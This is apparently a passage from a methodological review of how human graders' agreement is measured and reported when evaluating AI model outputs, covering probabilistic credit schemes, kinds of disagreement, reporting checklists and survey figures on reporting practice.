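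A consensus can still hide how hard the task was. The team started with 61 papers and kept 41. It left out papers when a third reading couldn't settle how many grading tasks they contained, as well as some others with complicated designs, so the agreement figures describe the easier papers.

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *STABLEVAL* that a majority vote throws away information about each reviewer's reliability and each item's ambiguity, so a ranking of AI systems can change when a few reviewers leave. Their method estimates how often each reviewer gives each grade to answers at each level of true quality. It then gives each answer partial credit based on the probability that it is good.

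Suppose that half of all answers are good. Lenient reviewer D passes 95% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, and strict reviewer E passes 80% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If D passes an answer and E fails it, the probability that it is good is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.50 \times 0.90} = 0.30$$

The answer gets a credit of 0.30. Averaging the two grades would give 0.5, and a third reviewer's deciding vote would give 0 or 1. A credit below 0.5 makes sense because a pass from D is weak evidence that the answer should pass.

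Bonagiri and colleagues define a stable ranking as one that stays the same when only a random subset of the reviewers is used. They argue that majority voting is unstable whenever a single vote decides an item, but their proof works only if the systems' scores are close. They also show that their own method becomes stable as the number of items grows, if its model of the reviewers is correct. But stability alone isn't enough, since a ranking in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable.

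*STABLEVAL* also assumes that every item has one true grade that nobody can observe. It preserves doubt about that grade but doesn't accept that two reviewers can both be right. If D and E disagree because they value different things, *STABLEVAL* would treat part of that difference as error. Guerdan and colleagues instead allow several reasonable grades for one item.

Kraus and Kroll think the right approach depends on the task, and they distinguish three kinds of content. The first can be observed directly, such as how often a name appears in a document, and disagreement about it is a mistake to correct. The second can be defined in guidelines but leaves room for reasonable disagreement, such as what an ambiguous picture shows. The third depends on personal experience and belief, such as whether a remark is sexist. For the second and third, they want researchers to keep the disagreement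 but use clear instructions and practice to remove careless errors.

Reviewers can have more than one kind of disagreement about the same output. If they disagree about whether every sentence of an MT-Bench travel post starts with the letter A, they can check it together, but discussing which post is more engaging may only show who argues better. If reviewers graded each quality separately, a researcher could resolve the first disagreement and report the second.

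### What guidance asks for

Rao and Callison-Burch wrote a reporting checklist for tests of model graders, but most of it applies equally to two human reviewers. They ask researchers to state the grading scale, how they handled ties and "cannot assess" marks, and what share of items they excluded because of those marks. They also ask for the full table of counts next to any agreement figure. With yes-or-no grades, the three most common correlation coefficients are always identical, so quoting all three adds no evidence. Readers also need the table to see which reviewer is stricter, because none of the coefficients shows this.

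When reviewers grade several criteria, the report should also describe how agreement was combined across them. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, kappa is 0.9 for an easy criterion and 0.2 for a hard one. Averaging the two gives 0.55, but pooling all the decisions gives about 0.85, which nearly hides the low agreement on the hard criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the checklist assumes reliable human grades, and that this assumption is doubtful for subjective tasks.

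*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends different agreement measures for different study designs. When two people grade every item on an ordered scale, it recommends a weighted measure, so the kappa reported for A and B should be the weighted 0.43, not the unweighted 0.32. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) advises researchers to report confidence intervals and analyse patterns of disagreement. *Consistency is Key* argues for measuring whether reviewers judge the same items the same way at a later date, and its systematic review found that language-technology papers rarely report this.

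NIST wants evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. Its own examples show why an average isn't enough. A group of language models averaged about 83% on both table-reading and formal-logic questions. But on the table questions, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, and their results varied more from one question to another, than on the logic questions. The kind of statistical model NIST used can also include a term for each reviewer, as Si and colleagues did for research ideas.

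### What papers report

Many papers leave out even the basic agreement figure. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a 2021 survey in which only 18% of 135 papers included any analysis of agreement. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 grading tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers named no agreement measure for 502 of 766 tasks (66%) in 2018–2021, or for 1,103 of 1,901 (58%) in 2022–2025. Some of these tasks had only one reviewer, so no agreement figure was possible. But the search favoured papers that mention human grading in their titles or abstracts, which may make reporting look better than it is.

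Papers explain what they did about disagreements even less often. These are the figures for 2022–2025:

| How the paper handled disagreements | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| No method described, or grades averaged or used as they were | 75.6% |
| Majority vote | 12.0% |
| Discussion | 5.5% |
| Decision by an expert | 2.2% |
| Third reviewer | 1.4% |
| Kept the full range of grades | 0.6% |
| Other, mixed or weighted voting | 2.7% |

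The 0.6% is 11 tasks out of 1,901, so keeping disagreement as information is still rare in practice, whatever its merits.

Studies that used people to evaluate models' outputs gave less detail than studies that used them to build datasets. In 2022, the main language-technology conferences introduced a checklist that covers human grading, among other topics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that reporting improved substantially immediately afterwards. Reporting was already improving before the checklist and improved more slowly after it.
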